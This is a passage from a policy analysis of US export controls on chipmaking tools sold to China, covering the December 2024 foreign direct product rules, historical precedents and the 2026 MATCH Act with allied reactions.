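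Chinese tools have so far succeeded mainly in making older chips. Shivakumar and his co-authors accept that the controls, which they criticise, have kept China from producing chips much beyond the 7-nanometre node. China's 7-nanometre lines still depend on ASML's immersion machines. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion machine from Shanghai Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier subsidiary, and in July 2026 The Information reported that an unnamed Chinese company had started to manufacture immersion machines. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology alliance, expects domestic lithography equipment to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030, according to Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. Xiang has reason to be optimistic, and even his forecast gives ASML several years before Chinese equipment becomes more competitive.

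Some supporters of controls consider a delay of that length enough. Kevin Xu, a former Commerce Department official, said in 2024 that making Huawei "recreate the wheel" might be a sufficient victory, Export Compliance Daily reported. He expected China to keep trying, so the executives' warning that it will eventually build its own tools does not rebut his view.

Sales outside China would be better evidence of Chinese toolmakers' success, since chipmakers elsewhere can buy from anyone. According to CSIS, Chinese toolmakers had 9.6% of their home market and 3.2% of the world market in 2023. If China bought about a third of the world's equipment that year, they sold almost nothing abroad. That may be changing. The House Select Committee on the CCP reviewed reports that a chipmaker with operations in the United States had bought tools from ACM Research, which the committee counts as Chinese,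 and had formally approved them for its production line.

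## The December 2024 rule on foreign-made tools

In December 2024 the Biden administration claimed jurisdiction over nearly every chipmaking tool in the world that contains a chip, but it let thirty-three countries ship theirs without an American licence. ASML and Tokyo Electron are based in two of those countries, so American critics of the allied rules now want the exemption withdrawn.

The administration was trying to close a gap in its rules. According to McGuire, it had learned that overseas subsidiaries of American and allied toolmakers were selling certain equipment without a licence to listed Chinese fabs that their parent companies could not ship tools to. American toolmakers build many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia, so the gap was potentially large.

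### One rule for tools, one for fabs

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two foreign direct product rules, which extend American jurisdiction to goods made abroad.

The first applies to a list of tools that BIS regards as useful only for advanced chips, including EUV machines, the better immersion machines and certain etching and deposition tools. It applies if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the tool is going to China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, whoever the buyer is.

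The second rule applies to many more tools but only a few buyers, those marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS attached the footnote to nine organisations it listed that month and seven already on the list, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). McGuire describes all sixteen as fabs engaged in advanced production. The rule applies if one of them takes any part in the deal, even as a middleman, or if the goods will go into equipment that it makes, buys or orders.

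BIS had first applied a rule of this kind to Huawei, and in 2022 it extended the approach to Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

### How one chip brings in a whole machine

An exporter has to settle two separate matters: whether the United States has jurisdiction over the machine, and whether the shipment needs a licence.

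Suppose a company in Malaysia designs an etcher and builds it entirely from Asian parts, including a control board with a simple chip from a fab in Taiwan. The fab used at least one American tool to make the chip, perhaps an inspection machine from KLA. Under the regulation, that tool is a "major component" of the fab and a product of American technology. The etcher therefore falls under American jurisdiction because it contains a chip made there.

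The company may not know which machines made the chips it uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deals with this by presuming that any given chip was made with at least one American tool, because supply chain data showed how common these tools are in chip fabs. A chip inside a machine is therefore a "red flag" that the exporter must resolve before shipping. In principle the exporter can rebut the presumption, but it would have to trace every chip in the machine and check assembly, testing and packaging too, because BIS counts these as part of making a chip.

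Older rules depended on how much of a product was American, and ASML's EUV machine fell below the 25% threshold. Under the 2024 rules, a single chip can be enough to bring a foreign-made tool under American controls. BIS also abolished the minimum threshold for these tools if they contain an American-made chip. The EUV machine would now need an American licence to go to China if the Netherlands were not exempt.

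McGuire thinks foreign companies would find it nearly impossible to redesign their tools to avoid the rules, since every tool contains an advanced chip and nobody can make one without American technology. That may overstate how advanced the chips have to be. By his own estimate, China could probably make 90-nanometre chips using only Chinese tools, and some control boards may need nothing better. But his conclusion is sound for the firms that matter most, ASML and Tokyo Electron. They would have to replace every chip in their machines with these 90-nanometre chips, which would be absurd for companies that compete on speed and precision.

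### The thirty-three countries

The exempt countries listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* are Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list.

A Japanese etcher with a chip in it is still under American jurisdiction. The exemption only removes the need for a licence, so BIS could withdraw it without making a new legal claim over Japanese goods. The exemption depends on where the shipment starts and generally not on who owns the exporter. However, it excludes any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country, so a Chinese group cannot escape the rules by setting up a subsidiary in Japan.

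Other countries can qualify for an exemption from the first rule by adopting equivalent controls, which means putting the tool on their own control list and applying the same policy to licence applications. The regulation exempts Japan by name. Japan might not have qualified otherwise, because it reportedly did not attach a presumption of denial to its 2023 controls.

### Three shipments of an etcher

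For example, a Footnote 5 fab in China might want to buy an etcher and have three possible suppliers: an American company's subsidiary in Malaysia, a South Korean company with a plant at home, and a Japanese company. Each supplier builds its machine in the country it ships from, and each machine contains at least one chip but so little other American content that no older rule applies.

The fab is considering three grades of etcher:

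- An ordinary plasma etcher, in category 3B991.
- A more capable one, in category 3B993, which can etch holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. Memory makers need such holes, but BIS accepts that these machines also have legitimate uses in making older chips.
- A specialised one, in category 3B001, which etches the vertical holes that connect stacked memory chips. High-bandwidth memory for AI depends on these connections.

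| Etcher | From the American subsidiary in Malaysia | From the South Korean plant | From Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| More capable | Licence needed | Licence needed unless South Korea has equivalent controls | No licence needed |
| Specialised | Licence needed unless Malaysia has equivalent controls | Licence needed unless South Korea has equivalent controls | No licence needed |

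The table covers only American licences under the two new rules. Japan may still require a Japanese licence for the specialised etcher.

Whether an ordinary etcher shipped from Malaysia needs an American licence depends on where the exporter's parent company is based. Malaysia is outside Country Group A:5, an American list of close partners. For exports from countries outside that group, the Footnote 5 rule covers the full range of tools if the exporter's parent is based outside the thirty-three countries. The United States is not one of the thirty-three, so an exporter with an American parent needs a licence even for the ordinary etcher. Japan is one of them, so if Tokyo Electron shipped from a plant in Malaysia, it would need a licence only for the more capable etcher.

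South Korea is in Group A:5 but is not one of the thirty-three. For tools shipped from South Korea, the Footnote 5 rule requires a licence only for those in category 3B993. This is surprisingly generous, given Applied Materials' earlier shipments to SMIC through South Korea. BIS has put most of the ion implanters it worries about in category 3B994, so one actually made in South Korea could generally go to a Footnote 5 fab without a licence.

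Japan is in Group A:5 and is one of the thirty-three countries, so none of the three etchers needs an American licence. An exporter whose ultimate parent was Chinese would need one for the more capable and specialised models.

The rules therefore restricted an American company's Malaysian subsidiary in much the same way as its parent, but left its Japanese competitor free to make the sale. The subsidiary can still apply for a licence, and the availability of an unrestricted Japanese machine would strengthen its application unless the fab's entry on the Entity List sets a stricter policy.

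### Why Washington exempted its allies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it exempted countries whose governments belong to international export control agreements and have the authority to control important chipmaking tools themselves. Membership alone does not explain which countries are exempt, because South Korea belongs to the main such agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, but is not exempt. BIS did not say whether it thought South Korea lacked the necessary authority.

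McGuire's account is more convincing. He says the administration exempted the Netherlands and Japan because it was still urging them to tighten their own controls. Both had already restricted many advanced tools, and the Dutch had extended their licence requirement to older immersion machines only three months earlier. Washington could have lost their cooperation if it had overridden their laws at that point.

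The exemption also kept the change small. BIS expected the whole package, which included new controls on high-bandwidth memory, to produce only 75 more licence applications a year.

The exemption remained in place after the administration that wrote it left office. As of October 2026, both rules still excluded shipments from Japan, according to TIMEWELL's *FDPR Foreign Direct Product Rule Expansion* (2026).

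### What early 2025 sales can show

American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese fabs in the three months after the rules appeared. McGuire takes this as a sign that the rules worked and that Washington could apply them more widely.

The timing fits, but on the day it issued the rules BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including nine of the sixteen Footnote 5 fabs. Listing a fab restricts direct shipments from the United States even without a new rule on foreign-made tools. Companies had until 31 December to comply with the main provisions, so the rules were not fully binding for the first of the three months.

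According to data from the House Select Committee on the CCP, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies also dipped in early 2025, although neither firm needed an American licence to ship from home. Something else probably reduced demand, such as the large purchases Chinese fabs had made in 2024. Sales to China also vary widely from quarter to quarter, even when the rules stay the same.

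The seven Footnote 5 organisations that were already on the Entity List could provide a better test. If shipments to them from American-owned factories in Malaysia and Singapore fell sharply after December 2024, while Japanese shipments did not, the new rules would be the likely cause. However, the committee's published figures do not separate sales by customer or factory.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence about whether Washington could enforce the rules against its allies' companies, because the firms that slowed their sales were American and used to obeying BIS.

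### Suspend first, exempt later

McGuire proposes that the Commerce Department suspend the exemption for all thirty-three countries. The department would tell each government that it could regain the exemption once its controls fully matched the American ones. If a country matched only some of them, Washington could waive its rules for the items that country already controlled and keep them for the rest.

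The House Select Committee on the CCP instead wants the administration to seek agreement first, using both incentives and pressure, and to apply the foreign direct product rule if that fails. The rule would then cover all sales to restricted companies, as well as sales to anyone in China of tools that can make advanced or moderately old chips. The MATCH Act would write this kind of threat into law.

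McGuire takes the coalition against Russia as a model. On 24 February 2022, less than a day after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, BIS announced two foreign direct product rules aimed at Russia and Belarus. Countries that adopted similar controls did not have to follow the American ones.

The precedent supports part of McGuire's plan. Washington negotiated with its main allies before the invasion and exempted the EU, Japan, Britain and several others from the start. South Korea is the best example of what he has in mind. It was not on the original list of exempt countries, and its companies worried about needing American licences. Within about two weeks it had promised similar controls and obtained an exemption. But South Korea was responding to an invasion by joining a coalition that already included almost every other rich democracy. The Netherlands and Japan would face a demand that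 they have partly resisted for years, over sales that their own laws allow.

For the proposal to match the restrictions on American companies, BIS would have to rewrite the licence requirements as well as delete Japan and the Netherlands from the list of thirty-three. If it only deleted them, both would still be in Country Group A:5, and the Footnote 5 rule would treat them like South Korea. Tokyo Electron could keep selling ordinary etchers to the sixteen fabs. ASML might also avoid the American requirement for its NXT:1980i, if BIS accepted the Dutch licence requirement for that machine as equivalent.

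The same is true of McGuire's plan to give Chinese toolmakers a Footnote 5 designation, which he hopes would cut them off from allied components. The rule covers complete tools and parts specially designed for those tools, so it would generally not cover standard parts such as vacuum pumps.

Suspending the exemption would also prevent American companies from supporting a licence application by pointing to an unrestricted Japanese machine, because the Japanese machine would need a licence too.

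### Sovereignty and retaliation

Both governments have insisted that their export controls are national decisions. Under McGuire's proposal, a company with a Dutch licence to export a Dutch-made machine could still need permission from Washington. Allies could still write their own laws, but their companies would be exempt from the American rules only if those laws achieved the same result. In 1996 the EU adopted a law forbidding European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and it could try to extend that law to chipmaking tools. If it succeeded, ASML would be unable to comply with both European and American law.

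Supporters reply that years of persuasion have left the largest gaps open. This is a fair point about the negotiations, but it does not answer the objection of principle.

China could retaliate against different countries depending on how the allies responded. After the United States issued the December 2024 rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to that country and restricted graphite, according to Holland & Knight (2024). If Japan and the Netherlands now copied the American restrictions to regain their exemption, they would be more obvious targets. If they refused and Washington imposed its own restrictions, they could tell Beijing that they had no choice. An American rule might therefore suit a government that privately wanted tighter controls but feared retaliation for adopting them. It would not protect the companies, since a Chinese law of 2026 allows Beijing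 to punish firms that abandon contracts because of foreign sanctions.

Washington has its own reason to hesitate, because a much broader restriction could end the truce for which it suspended the Affiliates Rule.

### Removing American parts

A rule that one chip can trigger is less open to the common objection that extraterritorial controls will make foreign companies stop buying American components. That was a real danger when the share of American parts decided whether a rule applied, because a company could get below the threshold by changing a few suppliers. Under a one-chip rule, ASML could replace every American component in a machine and still need a licence because of the tools used to make its Taiwanese chips.

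But companies also choose suppliers with future disputes in mind. If Washington used ASML's dependence on American components against it, ASML would have a reason to reduce that dependence, even if doing so did not free it from the existing rule. This would be slow, because only American firms make some of the parts. American suppliers could still lose some orders for simpler parts, without Washington gaining any control.

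### Enforcement abroad

If the Japanese or Dutch government opposed an investigation, BIS would find it much harder to get the kind of internal evidence it used against Applied Materials. But ASML and Tokyo Electron have American subsidiaries, which gives Washington some access and some leverage over them.

They would probably obey without much enforcement. A company that breaks American export rules can lose access to American goods and technology, and neither firm could make its advanced machines without them. But cutting off that access would also badly hurt the United States. Without American parts, ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone, including Intel and the other companies making advanced chips in the United States. A Dutch minister might reasonably bet that Washington would not carry out the threat, though ASML's lawyers might comply anyway.

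The number of applications could also be a problem. ASML alone shipped nearly 250 lithography machines to China in 2024. One application can cover several machines, but the number of applications could still easily exceed the 75 a year that BIS expected from the existing rules. A clear policy of refusal would reduce BIS's workload, because few companies would apply.

### The Soviet pipeline, 1982

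Opponents of the proposal have a strong precedent in the Reagan administration's attempt to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline.

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Ronald Reagan barred American companies from selling equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American technology under licence. Several European manufacturers had already signed contracts, some of them for turbines based on General Electric designs.

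Their governments told them to deliver. Britain forbade several companies to comply with the ban, using a law against foreign interference in trade. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to ship its compressors, and in response Washington cut it off from American exports. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, another American-owned company, to deliver equipment meant for the Soviet Union, holding that international law gave the United States no basis for applying its ban to a Dutch company in this way.

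Reagan withdrew the sanctions in November 1982, less than five months after extending them, and the pipeline went ahead. When he withdrew them, he announced that the allies had agreed to work on a common policy for trade with the Soviet bloc, but France said it was not a party to any such agreement.

The current dispute closely resembles the earlier one over sales to the Soviet Union. In both, the sales were lawful where the sellers were based, Washington claimed authority over foreign goods because they contained American technology, and allied companies had large contracts at stake. European governments complained then that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union, and the Dutch can now point to American licences for sales to SMIC and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

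The main difference is that Western Europe wanted the gas in 1982 and rejected the purpose of the ban, whereas the Netherlands and Japan accept that advanced chips can have military uses and already restrict many of the same tools. The United States also has more technical leverage now, because ASML needs a steady supply of American components, while European companies could still build much of the pipeline equipment without further American help. The pipeline case therefore makes allied resistance look likely, but it is less useful for predicting whether that resistance would succeed.

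### Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1987

Supporters can point to a case from five years later. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines that were harder to track.

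The sales broke rules that Japan and Norway had already accepted as members of CoCom, a committee through which Western countries agreed on what not to sell to communist states. The sellers had gotten the machines out of Japan by describing them as a simpler, permitted model.

When the affair became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol and called for a ban on the company's products. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Within months Japan increased the penalties for illegal exports and strengthened its licensing staff, and Norway also tightened its controls. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred Toshiba itself from most American government contracts for the same period. CISTEC, the Japanese foundation that later advised METI on chipmaking tools, was set up in 1989 because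 of the affair.

Japan's and Norway's response is good evidence that American pressure can make allies act quickly. But both countries were tightening enforcement of CoCom controls they had already agreed to, after companies had lied to evade them. Tokyo Electron can sell an uncontrolled etcher to an advanced Chinese fab without lying. CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is looser. The parallel would be closer if an allied company were proven to have broken its own country's controls to supply a Chinese fab. The best-documented recent violation by a large toolmaker was by an American company, Applied Materials, which shipped equipment to SMIC.

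The suspend-and-exempt proposal is closer to the pipeline sanctions, because it would override lawful allied sales. The Toshiba case suggests that Washington might get further by threatening a company's business in the United States than by claiming jurisdiction over its machines. That threat carried little risk for American buyers in 1987, when they could easily choose another brand of radio. Using it against ASML would hurt American chipmakers, because they have nowhere else to buy an EUV machine.

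## The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give American officials five to ten months to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking countries to adopt controls with the same practical effect as American ones. If a country did not, the Commerce Department would have to control that country's tools itself. The department already has the power to do this, as the December 2024 rule showed, but is not required to use it.

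By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put the MATCH Act in the annual defence bill but had not released the final wording. Four earlier versions are public: the bills introduced in the House and the Senate in April, a House committee's rewrite, and an amendment from June.

### What the bill would restrict

Every version combines a list of tools that Chinese-owned fabs could not buy with a group of facilities that could buy hardly anything.

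The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced in April, includes all immersion lithography machines in its list of tools, "regardless of overlay". This wording closes the gap that let ASML's NXT:1980i escape the Dutch controls of 2023 because of its overlay. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, are exempt, but new ones would not be.

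Officials could make the list much longer, because they would have to add any tool or component that China does not produce in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defines both conditions strictly. Chinese output would have to meet 75% of demand from China and the other countries of concern, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would have to consider the Chinese tool at least as good as the leading one. Chinese toolmakers supplied only about 40% of their home market for etching and deposition tools in 2025, so even fairly ordinary etchers might be added.

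The restricted facilities are advanced fabs, certain named chipmakers and all Chinese toolmakers. The ban on supplying them covers foreign goods that have any American content or contain a chip presumably made with American equipment.

The table shows how the House committee's version would work if the Netherlands and Japan did not match American controls.

| Transaction | Rules in late 2026 | Committee's version |
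|---|---|---|
| New immersion machine for an unlisted Chinese 28-nanometre fab | Dutch licence needed, which officials may grant | American licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Ordinary Japanese etcher for the same fab | Generally no licence needed | No change unless officials add such etchers to the list |
| Ordinary Japanese etcher for a 28-nanometre fab belonging to SMIC | Generally no licence needed | Prohibited |
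| Repair of an immersion machine at a Chinese-owned fab | Largely unrestricted, though some parts need a Dutch licence | American licence needed |
| Japanese vacuum pump with a control chip for Naura, a Chinese toolmaker | Generally no licence needed | Prohibited |
| New immersion machine for Samsung's existing plant in Xi'an | Dutch licence needed | Exempt from the country-wide control |

The bill would close all four gaps between American and allied rules: tools, buyers, servicing and components. It would cover more components than the plan to give Chinese toolmakers a Footnote 5 designation, which would generally leave out standard parts such as pumps.

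The servicing rule is also broader than most descriptions of it. The bill's definition of country-wide controls includes servicing, so ASML would need permission to repair an immersion machine even at a 28-nanometre fab that isn't on any list. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, describes the rule more narrowly, as covering machines at designated Chinese facilities.

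### How the versions differ

| | House bill, April | Senate bill, April | House committee, April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Chipmakers covered by name or by reference | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
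| Cryogenic etching tools | Listed | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years | After five years |

News reports disagree about which companies the MATCH Act names because they describe different versions of the bill. Tom's Hardware and Broadband Breakfast list five, which matches the bills introduced in April. ChinaTalk lists three, which matches the committee's rewrite, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). SMIC, CXMT and YMTC are easy to miss in the binding provisions because these identify them by citing a 2022 law on government purchases. The House bill also opens with a list of fifteen companies, ten of them toolmakers, but that passage only expresses the opinion of Congress.

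Leaving out Huawei and Hua Hong would not exempt their advanced fabs, since every version of the bill covers Chinese-owned advanced fabs. But Hua Hong's older fabs could keep buying ordinary Japanese etchers.

The committee also changed the rules on affiliates, which drew less notice. The bills introduced in April covered any facility that shared an owner with a Chinese toolmaker. This would have included SwaySure and Pengxinxu, which have the same state owner as the toolmaker SiCarrier, regardless of what kind of chip they made. The bills also covered companies that had joint research agreements with a Chinese toolmaker, which could include many fabs that test Chinese equipment. The committee's version drops both provisions and leaves officials to decide which affiliates to cover.

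The committee's version also drops more tools from the list than cryogenic etchers. Both April bills cover all of category 3B993, including the etchers that cut very deep holes for memory chips, unless officials exempt an item. The committee kept only the category's entry for lithography machines and removed that entry's overlay test, so the immersion ban survived. Lam and Tokyo Electron would keep more of their Chinese business under the committee's version.

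The June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is close to the committee's version. It would have officials consult allies when drawing up the lists and let the officials tell Congress confidentially that an ally had matched American controls. This could suit a government that wanted to tighten its licensing without announcing it to Beijing, as the Dutch and Japanese governments preferred in January 2023.

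### From enactment to American controls

If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the dates would be:

| Step | Senate bill | House committee's version |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with allies begin | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Officials finish identifying the tools and fabs | 2 March | 1 April |
| Officials report to Congress on the talks | 1 April | 1 May |
| Deadline for allies to match | 31 May | 29 August |
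| Latest deadline with an extension | 29 August | 28 October |

Officials could extend the Senate's deadline only once, and only if they certified that an ally was taking concrete steps towards equivalent controls. They would also have to tell Congress what they had done to stop China from stockpiling in the meantime. The extended deadline would be the same as the committee's normal one.

Commerce would also have to tighten its rules on American-made tools by the main deadline. The committee's version includes a clarification that the bill does not direct officials to adopt controls that would restrict American firms more than allied ones.

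The two versions differ in what happens after the deadline. Under the committee's version, Washington must act unless officials certify that all toolmaking allies have matched American rules, and the new controls apply to the countries that have not. Under the Senate bill, before Washington acts, officials must certify that they have exhausted diplomacy with a particular country and that further delay would materially harm national security. The Senate bill does not provide for cases where an ally has not matched the rules but officials think talks could still succeed. An administration that disliked the bill could delay certification on those grounds.

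Neither version of the MATCH Act sets a deadline for issuing the rules on foreign tools. The deadlines cover only the certification and the rules on American tools, so Commerce could meet both and still take months to write the foreign-tool rules.

The committee's version would let officials choose among several methods when they wrote the rules. They could withdraw the exemption that covers Japan and the Netherlands, restrict the use of American components in foreign machines, or issue guidance under General Prohibition 10. They would also have to send the heads of the foreign toolmakers letters setting out their obligations and the penalties. If an ally later matched the American controls, officials could lift those controls, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules.

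### How it reached the defence bill

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026. Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer sponsored the Senate bill. They announced it before 13 April, the date on its official text.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its rewritten version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. The committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists 21 other measures approved the same day, many of them unanimously.

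Baumgartner offered the bill as an amendment to the House defence bill in June. Rocco reports in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that the Senate's managers included it in their own package of changes to the defence bill in July, along with two bills on AI chips. Democrats then blocked debate on the defence bill, but their objections were to the Iran war and the cost of the package, according to a news report posted by Senator Banks's office (2026).

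The final version depended on private negotiations between the two chambers. On 12 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees called on Congress to pass the MATCH Act as part of the defence bill. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, did not signal his support until 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

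Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, 4 December). The article also reports that the three chip bills had changed little and that leaders expected to release the defence package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act now has a good chance of becoming law.

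Under the one concession to toolmakers that Eastland mentions, ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. The House committee made the same change in April, so the Senate appears to have accepted the House's position. It is unclear from Bloomberg's report whether allies would get 150 or 240 days, whether Huawei and Hua Hong are named, or whether the law would expire.

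### Where the White House stands

The administration has not been enthusiastic about the bill. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* cites a senior European official who told Politico that, when European officials complained, the administration replied that the bill came from Congress and that the administration had not wanted it. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, published by amuse on X, a conservative newsletter that opposes the bill, reports second-hand that the White House asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips.

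If the White House did want a narrower bill, it seems to have had little success. The immersion ban was still in the bill after talks between the chambers, which are usually the White House's last chance to get changes. In 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove a different chip bill from the defence package.

Trump could stop the MATCH Act only by vetoing the entire defence bill. He could more easily sign the bill and carry out the act slowly, and he has a reason to, because tighter chip controls could endanger the trade truce with China.

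### The sponsors' case

The sponsors mainly argue that companies competing for the same Chinese customers should face the same restrictions. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, said the bill would "create a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers" and keep growth and jobs in allied countries, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. Years of negotiation have not produced equal rules, which makes a legal requirement easier to defend.

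However, the bill would equalise the rules partly by tightening American ones, so Lam and Applied Materials could lose customers. Also, not all the figures in the debate show unfair competition. The newsletter amuse on X cites Moolenaar's finding that five toolmakers' sales to Chinese state-owned companies rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. Three of those toolmakers are American, so the increase is better evidence of strong Chinese demand than of allied firms taking American business.

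Supporters also want rules that a president cannot easily trade away. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths, and ChinaTalk notes that no president acting alone could undo the MATCH Act's controls. However, the House versions expire after five years, and officials could still approve sales under a presumption of denial, so ChinaTalk goes too far in calling the policy almost immutable.

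The security argument rests on China's dependence on foreign machines. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China could not make its own chips without them and probably would not be able to for years. This overstates the effect of a sales ban, because China already has more than 300 immersion machines, but it is more reasonable as a claim about new capacity. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, considers these machines the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control.

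### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government opposes the whole bill. Tom Berendsen, the foreign minister, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on preventing its passage. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Congress might have voted by then, but Trump could still decide how to implement the law.

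Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma confirmed on 4 December that the concession on servicing had not changed the Dutch position, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which cites Bloomberg. The concession is worth fairly little to ASML, which gets most of its Chinese revenue from machines. ASML would also still need American permission to repair Dutch machines it had exported legally.

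Sjoerdsma has said that if the bill passes, the Dutch will ask the administration not to enforce it. Non-enforcement has a recent precedent. In January 2025 Trump declined to enforce a law requiring the sale of TikTok's American business, and he kept extending the delay for about a year until the company reached a deal.

ASML would face much more legal risk if Commerce issued the rules but didn't enforce them than if it never issued them. If the rules were in force, a later administration could punish ASML for sales it made under Trump. The government generally has five years to bring an export control case, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 in April to extend that to ten. ASML's lawyers would probably tell it to comply with the rules even if Commerce wasn't enforcing them.

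If Commerce never issued the rules, ASML would face no new restrictions. Suing to make the department issue them would be difficult, because the House versions apply an existing law that exempts export control decisions from most judicial review. The Dutch therefore have more to gain from Commerce delaying the rules than from a promise to enforce them leniently.

### What the European Union could do

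The European Commission objects to the bill's method. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said after a meeting of EU trade ministers that allies should discuss and agree on export controls, not impose them on one another. During the meeting, he reportedly asked ministers to be discreet to avoid provoking Washington. European governments had hoped for months that Trump's pragmatic approach to chip controls would stop the bill, and an industry representative said those governments had reacted late.

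The EU's strongest legal tool is its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which took effect in December 2023. It applies when another country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The MATCH Act seems to fit, since it would threaten Dutch exports unless the Netherlands changed its export controls. The EU could respond with tariffs, limits on American companies' access to public contracts, or export restrictions of its own.

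The procedure is slow, however. The Commission normally has four months to examine a case, and member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether it involves coercion. The two steps take about 180 days in total, which is longer than the Senate's 150-day deadline but shorter than the committee's 240. The EU must then try to negotiate before it retaliates. If it wanted a decision before the American controls took effect, it would have to start soon after enactment.

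Many member states might not want a trade war over ASML's sales to China. Germany has a direct interest, because Zeiss supplies ASML's optics and Trumpf supplies the lasers for its EUV machines. Countries without such companies would have less to gain and would still face American retaliation.

The EU could also extend its 1996 law that bars European companies from complying with certain American sanctions. It extended the law in 2018, when Trump restored sanctions on Iran, but the French oil company Total still gave up its Iranian gas project to protect its access to American finance. ASML depends on American components as well as American customers, so it would be even less likely to defy Washington.

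The Dutch could apply pressure more directly by delaying ASML's deliveries to the United States. Dutch controls on its advanced machines cover exports to every country outside the EU. Intel designed its next manufacturing process to accommodate ASML's most advanced EUV machines, and Elon Musk says he wants to use that process at a large chip plant in Texas. Critics quoted by IO+ argue that ASML gives Europe more geopolitical influence than anything else it has. But delaying deliveries would harm ASML's best customers and could make Washington's response much harsher. Even hinting at slower licences might get attention in Miami.

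### Japan and China

Japan's position is harder to establish than the Dutch one, though the bill would affect Japanese companies in more ways. Nikon makes immersion machines, Tokyo Electron sells many kinds of tools to Chinese fabs, and other Japanese firms supply parts to Chinese toolmakers. Japan may find it easier than the Netherlands to comply. If CISTEC is right that existing Japanese law allows a list of restricted buyers, Tokyo could adopt one while the Dutch were still debating whether to accept the idea in principle.

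China is widely expected to retaliate, for example by further restricting exports of critical raw materials to the United States and Europe. It could also use its 2026 decrees to punish ASML for obeying the American rules.

Allies that matched the American controls would be more obvious targets for Chinese retaliation than allies that refused and left Washington to act. Chinese threats could therefore make allies less willing to match the controls, even if their companies would lose the same sales either way.

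### Predicted effects

#### Advanced chips

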